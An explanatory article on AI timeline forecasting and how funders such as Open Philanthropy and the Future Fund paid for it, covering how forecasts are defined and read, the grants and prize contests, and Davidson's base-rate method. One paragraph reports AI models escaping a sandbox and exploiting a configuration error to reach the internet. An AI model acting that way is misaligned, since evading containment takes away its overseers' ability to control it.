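# Research on AI timelines and its role in AI risk philanthropy

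## What does an AI timeline estimate?

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) reaches a stated level of capability or impact. Forecasters build one by surveying AI researchers, by extending trends in computing power or AI performance, or by reasoning from how often comparable breakthroughs have happened. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015) dates the earliest expert survey to 1973, and the field was still small when it was published. Since about 2015, foundations that fund work on the risks of advanced AI have paid for timeline research for practical reasons. A foundation that expects very powerful AI within five years has reason to spend faster, and on different projects, than one that expects it in fifty.

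Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser worked, began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and its main donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, when it reported having directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The much shorter-lived FTX Future Fund drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its staff resigned in 2022 as the exchange went bankrupt.

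### Reading the distribution

Forecasters usually report a timeline as three dates, by which they give the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The 50% date is the median. The range from the 10% date to the 90% date is the 80% interval, and it is often very wide.

For example, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* made him known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo estimated when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year (the mode) was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast extends much further after the mode than before it because the event cannot happen in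 the past but can be late by any amount.

Ord also divides the same curve by American presidential term, giving 28% to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. Suppose that the current term ends in January 2029 without such AI, and that Kokotajlo learns nothing else. The 28% is then ruled out and the other 72% is scaled up to 100%, so the next term now has a probability of 35/72, or 49%. The median moves from 2030 to about the start of 2033. A forecaster's median can therefore move back by more than two years without any change in their beliefs about how AI progress works.

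Confusing the mode with the median also causes errors. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a newer central estimate and reported the gap as a postponement. Kokotajlo's median for AGI (artificial general intelligence, by which the group means the expert-level AI just described) had moved later, from 2028 to December 2030, but he had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027.

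For a funder, the chance that AGI arrives soon can matter more than the median arrival date. When the Future Fund offered a prize in 2022 for work that would change its views on AI, Beckstead, who then worked there, gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. He described his probability curve as roughly a trapezoid, about twice as high at the start as at the end of the century, with a long tail after that. These figures imply a probability of about 1% a year at first and about 0.5% a year by 2100, with a median in the early 2080s. Although that median was about sixty years away, AI was one of the fund's top priorities. A one-in-five chance within about twenty years is enough to justify that if the event is as large as the fund believed. Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI risk a priority in 2016 relied on a similar estimate, at least a 10% chance within 20 years.

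Ord argues for hedging by giving near dates somewhat more attention than their probability alone warrants, because the world would be least prepared in the early years. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

The early tail is also the hardest part of a forecast to check, so a funder who acts on it is relying on the estimate that experience will be slowest to correct. Muehlhauser reports a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists in which the median answer for the 10% point was 2024. Few people would claim that the machine in question existed by then, but this hardly counts against the survey, since an event given a 10% chance of happening by some year should fail to happen by then nine times in ten.

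### Which event?

Open Philanthropy chose an event that it could recognise by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a great deal to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

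- It can do everything that human scientists would have to do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs worldwide or for more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

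Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He wanted a broader target than AGI, one that would include a system that transformed a few fields of science but was useless at most jobs.

People kept underestimating how big a change Muehlhauser meant by "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history and pointed out that the industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, found that some writers set a much lower bar, using the term for changes on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Under Muehlhauser's definition, the change need not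 have played out by the forecast date, as long as AI has made it more or less inevitable. The date could therefore pass before anything unusual shows up in the economic statistics.

The alternative is to define the event by what machines can do. Muehlhauser's 2015 study started from "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and made it more exact with four adjustable parameters: the share of occupations, the skill level to match, the training time and the cost. He offered one main setting and two variants, one for people interested in the job market and one for people worried about losing control of AI. Later definitions fit these parameters reasonably well. Beckstead counts AGI as achieved when, for any job that any human can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023),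 in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked essay writers about AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks.

| Event | Share of work | Skill to match | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, main setting (Muehlhauser) | 95% of occupations on the US official list | Median worker | 6 months or less | Up to 10,000 times a worker's |
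| Variant for the job market | 70% of occupations | Median worker | 12 months | Same as a worker's |
| Variant for loss of control | Selected occupations, such as AI research and computer security | 90th percentile | 1 month | Any |
| Transformative AI, jobs test (Karnofsky) | Tasks behind most jobs, or over half of wages, in 2016 | Not stated | Not stated | About the same as a worker's |
| Future Fund's AGI (Beckstead) | Any job | Whoever can do the job | Not stated | $25 an hour or less |
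| Open Philanthropy's AGI (Schukraft and Favaloro) | Nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks | Not stated | "Quickly" | About a worker's or less |

Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still give dates more than a decade apart if they make different assumptions about cost. One may be estimating when a machine can first do the work, even at an enormous price, and the other when a machine can do it for less than an ordinary wage. If the first such machine cost 10,000 times that wage to run, and the price halved every year, the two dates would be about 13 years apart.

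The share of occupations also matters because a threshold of "all" or "nearly all" depends on the jobs AI masters last. Muehlhauser expects that when a machine reaches human level in the last required occupation, it will already be vastly better than people at most of the others. Beckstead addressed this by also counting AI as AGI if it causes a comparably profound transformation, even if it cannot replace people everywhere, for instance in giving emotional support. This makes the definition vaguer, because somebody has to judge which transformations are comparable.

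Kokotajlo's forecasts show that a date can differ with the choice of threshold even when beliefs about progress are the same. In January 2026, his median for AGI was December 2030. His median for a lower threshold, the automated coder, was late 2029, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The two dates are about a year apart but reflect the same view of AI. By April, he had changed his view and moved his automated coder median to mid-2028. Someone who saw only the January date for AGI and the April date for the automated coder would overestimate that change by about a year.

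A commenter on Ord's essay argued that it is better to forecast only events that can be measured. Ord's own threshold is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The commenter objected that people could argue for years over whether AI had crossed it. Ord replied that with a more precise threshold, such as the replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs, the forecaster must still work out how that date relates to the deadline that matters, for instance the date by which researchers need to have made AI safe. He added that the forecaster gets stuck on the last 1% of jobs, which people may keep for legal or personal reasons. Ord's argument is stronger for planning grants, but measurable events are better for judging forecasters, because a threshold that nobody can check gives no record of their accuracy.

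### Arrival and the speed of change afterwards

An AI timeline estimates when AI will reach a given milestone. The speed of progress after that is a separate estimate. The transition from something like AGI, or the full automation of coding, to AI vastly more able than people is usually called takeoff. AI Futures Project considers takeoff at least as important to forecast as the arrival date, and notes that it gets far less attention.

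Forecast dates for different AI milestones can move in opposite directions. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the AI Futures Project's computer model did, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. His gap between the two milestones was about three years shorter than the model's because he thought the model left out the acceleration from automating hardware research and the wider economy. In August 2026, the group revised the model to account for the training run a company must carry out before better software yields a better AI model. This made very fast takeoffs less likely but barely changed the forecast arrival dates.

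A funder needs to estimate both when AGI will arrive and how long the next stage will take. Suppose two forecasters agree on 2032 for AGI, but one expects the next stage to take ten years and the other six months. In the slow case, the arrival of AGI serves as a warning, and a foundation with money in reserve can still do a lot with it. In the fast case, the foundation must achieve nearly all its goals by 2032. The definition of AGI matters too, because a strict one that requires AI to handle even the occupations hardest to automate puts more of the change before the AGI date and less after it.

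### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Some forecasts estimate when an event will happen, while others estimate when it would happen if nobody deliberately held AI back. Respondents to the survey behind the 2024 figure above had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and to decide for themselves whether a ban or a moratorium would be one. Muehlhauser's list of disruptions that could upset a forecast did include reluctance to continue AI development, for example because of widespread safety concerns, along with societal collapse and quantum computing.

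Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. Its published notes implied that they did, but its forecasters had not thought much about it, and some were explicitly assuming the opposite. The project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI going "as fast as is technically feasible", which it considers more informative than guessing how likely various degrees of slowdown are.

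The relation between the two kinds of forecast is simple. Write *s* for the probability of a deliberate slowdown. Then, for any year *T*:

P(AI by *T*) = (1 − *s*) × P(AI by *T*, if no slowdown) + *s* × P(AI by *T*, if slowdown)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 50% if nobody slows AI development and 20% if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown, *s*, is 30%. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2030 is then 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. A reader who mistook the conditional median of 2030 for an unconditional forecast would overestimate that chance by nine percentage points.

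Events in 2026 made it harder to leave *s* out. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, after tightening its security, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

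These pauses hardly change a forecast date by themselves. The September pause lasted less than a month, which is negligible in an interval that runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. The pauses do bear on *s*, though it is hard to say by how much, and a forecaster who sets *s* at zero should now explain why. One company stopping briefly to repair its own security is very different from an industry or a government deciding to hold AI back for years, and only the latter would shift the median much.

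Funders need different forecasts for different decisions. A funder planning when to spend needs the unconditional forecast, because its money has to last until AI actually arrives. For grants to slow AI down, the conditional forecast is the natural baseline, because it describes what happens if the grants have no effect.

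## Why did funders make timelines a research specialism, and what did they pay for?

When Open Philanthropy began to consider funding work on AI risk, it had very few forecasts to plan with. Muehlhauser wrote his 2015 review to establish what people knew about when high-level machine intelligence was likely to arrive, and concluded that they knew "very little". His own 70% interval was about 10 to 120 years, or roughly 2025 to 2135. He called even that unstable, and thought that if he forgot his answer and was asked again, he might well say 15 to 90 years.

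An interval that wide is little use for planning, because the right rate of spending is very different at each end. Open Philanthropy had its own staff research the question, and later paid other organisations to do so too, rather than deciding that the date was unknowable and hedging across the whole range.

### What the 2015 review had to go on

Muehlhauser did not search the literature, because he had followed it since 2011 and it was small enough for him to know where the best work was. Much of that work came from AI Impacts, a project where Katja Grace and Paul Christiano published research on forecasting human-level AI. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) tried to list every analysis she could find of when human-level AI would arrive. Although she set a low bar for inclusion, the list was short. She blamed this partly on her own oversights and partly on "the world's neglect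 of worthy research".

Most of the surveys had poor samples, made up of people who were not AI scientists, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or whoever the organiser happened to know. Only the poll of the most-cited living AI scientists avoided all these faults, and its median estimate gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2050. Forecasts published by individuals also tended to cluster around 2040 to 2050, but Muehlhauser suspected that habit explained some of this. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because they would need to see a path to it to predict anything sooner, and predicting anything later sounds overconfident. By his rough reading of the data, the median forecast had moved about one year later with each year that passed.

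Other forecasters estimated how much computation the human brain does and when that much computing power would become affordable. One set of assumptions implied that hardware equal to a brain already cost about $3 an hour, while another put the date between 2042 and 2087. Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Forecasters who adjusted for the difficulty of software seemed to do so by gut feeling.

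The hardware extrapolations agreed surprisingly well with the surveys, but this was weak evidence for either. The surveyed experts may simply have adopted the hardware forecasts that the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made famous.

Muehlhauser also described setting a lower bound on timelines by listing what AI could not yet do and imagining the shortest path from there. In 2015, no single AI system could beat every game for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Someone who took games as a good measure of progress might allow at least 15 years before AI matched people at every PlayStation 3 game. He used this kind of reasoning to rule out high-level machine intelligence within ten years, though he had not seen anyone base such a bound on much more than intuition.

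He found it just as hard to learn why forecasters disagreed. Almost none of them had published enough of their reasoning for a critic to identify the wrong number. In conversation he could sometimes change a person's mind about one part of the argument, such as how much weight to give past failed forecasts, but they rarely changed their date. He suspected that people's arguments had little to do with how they had arrived at their dates, and acknowledged that this might be true of him too.

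To solve that problem, forecasters needed to write out a model in which changing one assumption changes the date by a known amount; more data would not have been enough. Muehlhauser's own suggestions were more modest. He wanted the survey of leading AI scientists repeated every three to five years, with a larger sample and a better response rate. He also proposed a structured exchange between people who had studied the question for years and AI scientists whose answers differed widely.

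### A priority that outsiders could not check

In 2016, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or higher, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or higher. He wrote that AI risk would probably have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas even without this belief, but that the belief was important to ranking it as highly as he planned to.

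Karnofsky thought the surveys collected off-the-cuff answers and that trends gave him little to go on. He relied more on long discussions about recent progress and remaining obstacles with a few technical advisers, mainly Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were his friends and early in their careers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. His view also drew on many unrecorded conversations, so he did not expect to convince a sceptic.

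This was an awkward basis for a large programme. Karnofsky had good access to capable researchers and made a cautious claim, but outsiders could not repeat the conversations or find where they might have gone wrong, so anyone who doubted the 10% could only decide how far to trust him.

### The case for a separate team

Open Philanthropy responded by setting up a research function called worldview investigations. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* that it would identify debatable beliefs that drove the choice of causes, examine the arguments for and against them, and write up the results. His example was a claim he had made in 2016, that transformative AI had a non-trivial chance of arriving by 2036. The function's first leader was Nick Beckstead, later of the Future Fund.

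Karnofsky explicitly gave two reasons. First, these beliefs affected how Open Philanthropy ranked whole causes, so a mistake in one could misdirect far more money than a mistake about a single grant. Second, written reports would make it easier for outsiders to understand and criticise the reasoning. He said it would be a major benefit if this changed Open Philanthropy's mind or the minds of people who disagreed with it.

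The first of these reasons implies an economy of scale, although Karnofsky did not describe it that way. Estimating a timeline takes the same amount of work whether it informs one grant or a thousand. But an error in a shared estimate pushes every grant in the same direction, whereas some of the errors in grant-makers' separate guesses would cancel out. Sharing an estimate therefore makes outside criticism more valuable, so Karnofsky's two reasons support each other.

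Publication allowed people to criticise Karnofsky's reasoning, which nobody could have done with his conversations of 2016. After he summarised the evidence on his blog in 2021, a team in a contest run by Training for Good chose to critique the post. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* criticised both his claims and how he had communicated them.

A third reason for a specialism is that the work needs unusual skills. Karnofsky said that the questions drew on several fields and did not match the methods of any one of them. His team's reports deal with matters such as the computing power of the brain and the rate of past technological breakthroughs. This suggests, though Karnofsky did not say so, that timelines research needs statistics, economics and data on hardware more than skill in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).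 If so, a funder can expand timelines research without taking many people away from alignment. But the two fields are far from separate. Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote two of the main reports, both later wrote about how AI systems might take power from people.

The last reason funders supported timelines research is that hardly anyone else was doing it. Six years after Muehlhauser's review, Karnofsky was still asking in *AI Timelines* why there was no robust expert consensus on the question. Funders reported the shortage more often than they explained it. A plausible explanation is that universities reward work that fits within a discipline, while AI companies have commercial reasons to keep forecasts of their own progress private.

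### The in-house reports

Open Philanthropy had expected the work to be hard, but it turned out to be even harder. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that an analyst had to learn several large literatures, knowing they would never be a true expert in any of them, and then spend a long time getting comments from people who were. The analyst also had to keep deciding which sub-questions deserved a thorough answer and which needed only a quick one. The team had gained one member, Tom Davidson, but Karnofsky still considered the area very hard to hire for.

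The team began with several questions about AI risk. As it learned how long each would take, it dropped all but the question of whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within a couple of decades. Its original target for 2020 was fairly thorough write-ups on one or two key beliefs. By the time of Karnofsky's review, it had three drafts in progress, all on different aspects of the belief that there was such a case.

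Open Philanthropy published the reports over the following year. In *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power, Cotra's draft forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, Davidson's forecast based on the history of other technologies, and David Roodman's study of long-run economic growth. The team then studied the risks that transformative AI might pose and, outside AI, how much Open Philanthropy should value a year of healthy life. Staff continued to write about timelines, but the team had worked only on them for just about two years.

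Open Philanthropy never adopted the reports as an official forecast. In *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, the foundation introduces them with a warning that it has no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagree. Its grant-makers could therefore draw on the same arguments and still reach different dates. This limits how much work the reports save, since a grant-maker who rejects a report's conclusion still has to make a separate estimate. It also reduces the risk that one error affects every grant.

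### Paying other organisations

From 2021 Open Philanthropy also funded much related external work. Two organisations received most of the money for work relevant to AI timelines. Epoch AI studies trends in machine learning to understand how fast AI is progressing. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people make forecasts, especially about catastrophic risks. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, whose research made superforecasters well known.

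| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $1.96 million | General support |
| Epoch AI | $188,558 | "Worldview investigations" related to AI |
| Epoch AI | $6.92 million | General support |
| Epoch AI | $68 million over three years (2026) | Renewal and expansion |
| FRI | $275,000 (October 2021) | Tetlock's planning work |
| FRI | $6.3 million over three years (December 2022) | Research on forecasting methods, and a new platform |
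| FRI | $10.08 million over three years | Methods, estimates of existential risk, early warning signs |
| FRI | $100,000 | A test of how well language models forecast |

The smallest Epoch grant shows the connection with the in-house team most clearly, because Open Philanthropy used the team's name to describe the work it was funding. The general support grants were much larger and let Epoch choose its own projects.

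Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, announced the renewal in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, describing the $68 million as more than double its support over the previous four years. That earlier support must therefore have been under $34 million, or less than $8.5 million a year, compared with almost $23 million a year under the renewal. Muehlhauser was one of the two grant-makers who recommended the renewal, eleven years after his review.

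Not all of this spending was on timelines. Epoch is using the renewal to expand its data collection and benchmarking (testing AI models on standard sets of tasks) and to start programmes on the economics of AI. Forecasters can use such data whatever their views, and the data keep some value even if every forecast based on them fails. Muehlhauser had found in 2015 that trends in software were poorly measured, so funding measurement seems sensible.

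In the same announcement, the person who leads Coefficient Giving's grants on AI safety and biosecurity reports expecting transformative AI sooner than before, largely because of progress in AI capabilities, AI that can program with little supervision, AI companies' growing revenue, and daily use of AI. These reasons don't include a model of when transformative AI will arrive, but they do include capabilities and revenue, which an organisation like Epoch can track.

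FRI's grants instead paid for better ways of collecting human judgment. Its research includes estimates of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential) and methods for questions whose answers nobody will know for decades. AI timelines are one application among several. Good Ventures listed the $10.08 million under forecasting (*Forecasting Research Institute*), while Open Philanthropy paid the $100,000 from its AI risk budget.

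### The separate forecasting programme

For a while, forecasting had its own budget. Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, announced that it had become an official focus area with two full-time staff. Muehlhauser's AI governance team had previously handled forecasting grants. The new programme was meant to improve important decisions in many areas, including global health and catastrophic risk, so AI timelines were only a small part of its remit. The largest forecasting grants before its launch included almost $8 million to a University of Maryland laboratory, for two platforms for answering policymakers' questions. Metaculus, a website where people submit and compare forecasts, had received $8.5 million in two grants.

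Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, said in a comment on the announcement that he did not count the grants to Epoch as forecasting grants and did not expect the new programme to cover them. Open Philanthropy had thus divided work on timelines between two budgets, treating data on AI progress as part of AI risk and general research on human forecasting as a separate cause.

That division complicated the public argument over whether forecasting deserved charitable money. Several commenters doubted that it did and described forecasting as a hobby that had got out of hand. Habryka, another commenter, replied that AI timelines work had probably shifted more charitable capital than any other research of the previous few years, though he offered this as a guess, without figures. Even if he was right, this was a weak defence of the new programme, because much of the work he had in mind, such as the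 in-house reports, came from outside it.

A better defence was that Open Philanthropy needed good forecasts for its own grants. Tereick confirmed that this need had partly motivated earlier grants and expected it to remain important. He also noted that forecasting had taken only about 1% of the foundation's spending, so it did not have to become a large industry to justify the cost.

Coefficient Giving closed the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, on 30 March 2026. In February it had added a note to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, saying that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer proposals than it had announced. It now makes its key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, it had counted 31 forecasting grants worth more than $44 million, a total smaller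 than the Epoch renewal alone. Forecasting as a general cause lost its separate budget in the same year that funding for measuring AI progress rose steeply, which suggests that Coefficient Giving now values forecasting mainly for what it adds to work on particular problems.

### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

In September 2022, Beckstead published the Future Fund's probabilities for three propositions and how much it would pay for changing each one. Grants show what a funder wants to know, but a prize can also show which answers would make it act differently, if the funder states in advance how much its beliefs must change.

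| Proposition | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Humanity loses control of AGI and goes extinct or loses most of its potential, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead said that better answers could change how the fund allocated hundreds of millions of dollars. He set the thresholds far from his own estimates because large changes would affect the fund's work more clearly and be easier to recognise. An essay that moved his 2043 estimate from 20% to 15%, or to 30%, would not have qualified for the $500,000 prize, presumably because the fund would have made much the same grants. He offered nothing for raising the 2100 estimate, so greater certainty that AGI would come this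 century would apparently have made little difference either. He offered the same prizes for changing his estimate of the risk that AGI would pose once it existed as for changing the 2043 estimate.

The thresholds are closer than they look. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to reach them:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if AGI arrives by 2043, divided by the probability of seeing it if AGI does not. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, and a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so moving from 20% to 10% takes evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by then. Moving from 20% to 45% takes evidence that is about 3.3 times as likely if it does. The $1.5 million prizes required ratios of about 8 and 12.

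A ratio of two or three, which counts as weak evidence in many fields, would have been enough here to redirect a large foundation. Beckstead called his figures fair betting odds and said they were not based on detailed models confirmed by strong empirical regularities.

The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three propositions, and the same amount for a standard critique of its position. To reassure entrants who doubted that it would judge its critics fairly, it arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some of the entries and recommend further prizes. The fund collapsed with FTX before the deadline, so nobody found out whether offering $1.5 million would produce an argument strong enough to change its views. Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

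Open Philanthropy (2023) called its own contest the "spiritual successor" to that competition, and hoped that people who had already started an entry would now publish it. The contest offered $225,000 across six prizes, less than half of what the Future Fund had promised for one sufficiently persuasive essay. Entrants could address either the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. There was no fixed threshold to reach, and an essay could win credit by changing a judge's central estimate or the shape of their probability distribution, or by clarifying what further research would be worth doing.

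Before the contest, the judges' own probabilities for AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, the same two figures the Future Fund had set as its thresholds for a similar definition of AGI. Judges on the same foundation's panel, with the same reports available to them, already differed by more than the Future Fund had thought enough to change its grants. Four years of worldview investigations had given them a common set of arguments but had not brought their estimates close together. For a funder in this position, deciding whose timeline to use may matter more than refining any one timeline.

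The contest drew 135 entries. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft (2023) named six winning essays. Judging by their titles, only one, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, was mainly about when advanced AI would arrive. It argued that financial markets were not expecting advanced AI within 30 years. The other five dealt mostly with whether AI would be dangerous. Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse everything in the winning essays and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen others. He announced no change in the panel's probabilities.

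Open Philanthropy gave its largest award to work that nobody had entered in its essay contest. It paid FRI $75,000 for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the foundation's views on AI. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making and debating forecasts for the tournament. Open Philanthropy had not funded it, but had since made the $6.3 million in grants to FRI. The strongest challenge in this case came from an organisation with the staff to run a large study, although an open call for essays is cheap and can reach people unknown to the funder.

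## What can be said about the date without a model of AI?

Most AI timelines depend on some account of how AI improves. A funder who distrusts all such accounts may still need a date. Researchers have tried to estimate one from evidence that has little to do with how AI works: how long other ambitious technologies took to develop, how the world economy has grown over thousands of years, and the interest rates investors accept on government bonds.

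### Counting years without success

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI began as a field at a Dartmouth workshop. This person has heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks what chance this person should give in 2021 to AGI arriving by the end of 2036. He chose 2036 partly to compare his answer with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least 10% within 20 years.

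The simplest answer uses Laplace's rule of succession. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and initially assumes that every value of that chance is equally likely. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, it gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and a forecaster who starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after 64 failures.

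Davidson's solution is to choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability, by looking at comparable technologies. Write it as 1/*N*. In the version he prefers, the forecaster acts as if they had already seen *N* imaginary trials, one of them a success, and then adds the real failures. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next year is therefore 1/(*N* + *n*). Setting *N* at 2 gives Laplace's rule. The chance of failing in all of the next *m* years is

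(*N*+*n*−1)/(*N*+*n*) × (*N*+*n*)/(*N*+*n*+1) × … × (*N*+*n*+*m*−2)/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1)

Each denominator except the last cancels the numerator that follows it, which leaves (*N*+*n*−1)/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1). Subtracting this from 1 gives

P(AGI within the next *m* years) = *m*/(*N*+*n*+*m*−1)

Davidson's central value for *N* is 300. With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

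A first-trial probability of 1/*N* implies an even chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years, so *N* = 300 gives an even chance of AGI within about three centuries of 1956. Davidson mostly compared AGI with ambitious technologies and discoveries that established scientific fields had pursued. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them had succeeded, so he assumed a more conservative 25% chance within the first 100 years, which gives 1/300. The rate at which mathematicians settle well-known conjectures suggests about 1/170, though he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. Inventions that transform work and society as deeply as AGI might are so rare that they suggest a figure below 1/130. He considered all these comparisons weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

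The next table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 for several values of *N* and two start dates. Davidson considered 2000 as an alternative start date because that is about when a very large project could first afford computing power comparable to the brain's. The last two columns show the updated chances if 2026 also ends without AGI.

| First-trial probability | Seen from the end of 2020, start in 1956 | Seen from the end of 2020, start in 2000 | Seen from the end of 2026, start in 1956 | Seen from the end of 2026, start in 2000 |
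|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 43% | 12% | 27% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

Within Davidson's preferred range, the choice of *N* matters much more than the start date. Someone who initially expected to wait 300 years learns little from 64 years of failure, and not much less from 20. So a forecaster who uses this method and puts the probability of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have thought AGI extremely hard before anyone tried to build it, because the long record of failure isn't enough to lower the estimate that far.

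People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a full trial cuts the 4% to about 0.2%. Davidson thinks this overcounts the early years, because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times that a year's effort achieved far less. He weighted the years before 1956 by population, economic growth and technological progress, each in turn, and found that together they were worth only about 140 to 220 modern years, which lowers the estimate to about 3%.

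Updating the calculation also shows the method's main weakness, which is that it ignores what AI systems have learned to do since 2020. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 16/379 to 10/379 only because six of the sixteen years have passed. A new sixteen-year forecast, running to 2042, gives 16/385, which is still about 4%. Davidson intended the method to provide a starting point that forecasters could adjust for evidence about AI itself, so the result is a poor final answer for anyone who has that evidence.

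### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1957. As an alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial. He set the first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for US research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. AI has grown faster, by about 11% a year if the number of peer-reviewed papers is a fair guide. Each year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, which raises *n* from 64 to about 160 and *m* from 16 to about 40. The formula now gives 40/499, or 8%. The additional past failures lower the estimate, but the additional future trials raise it by more.

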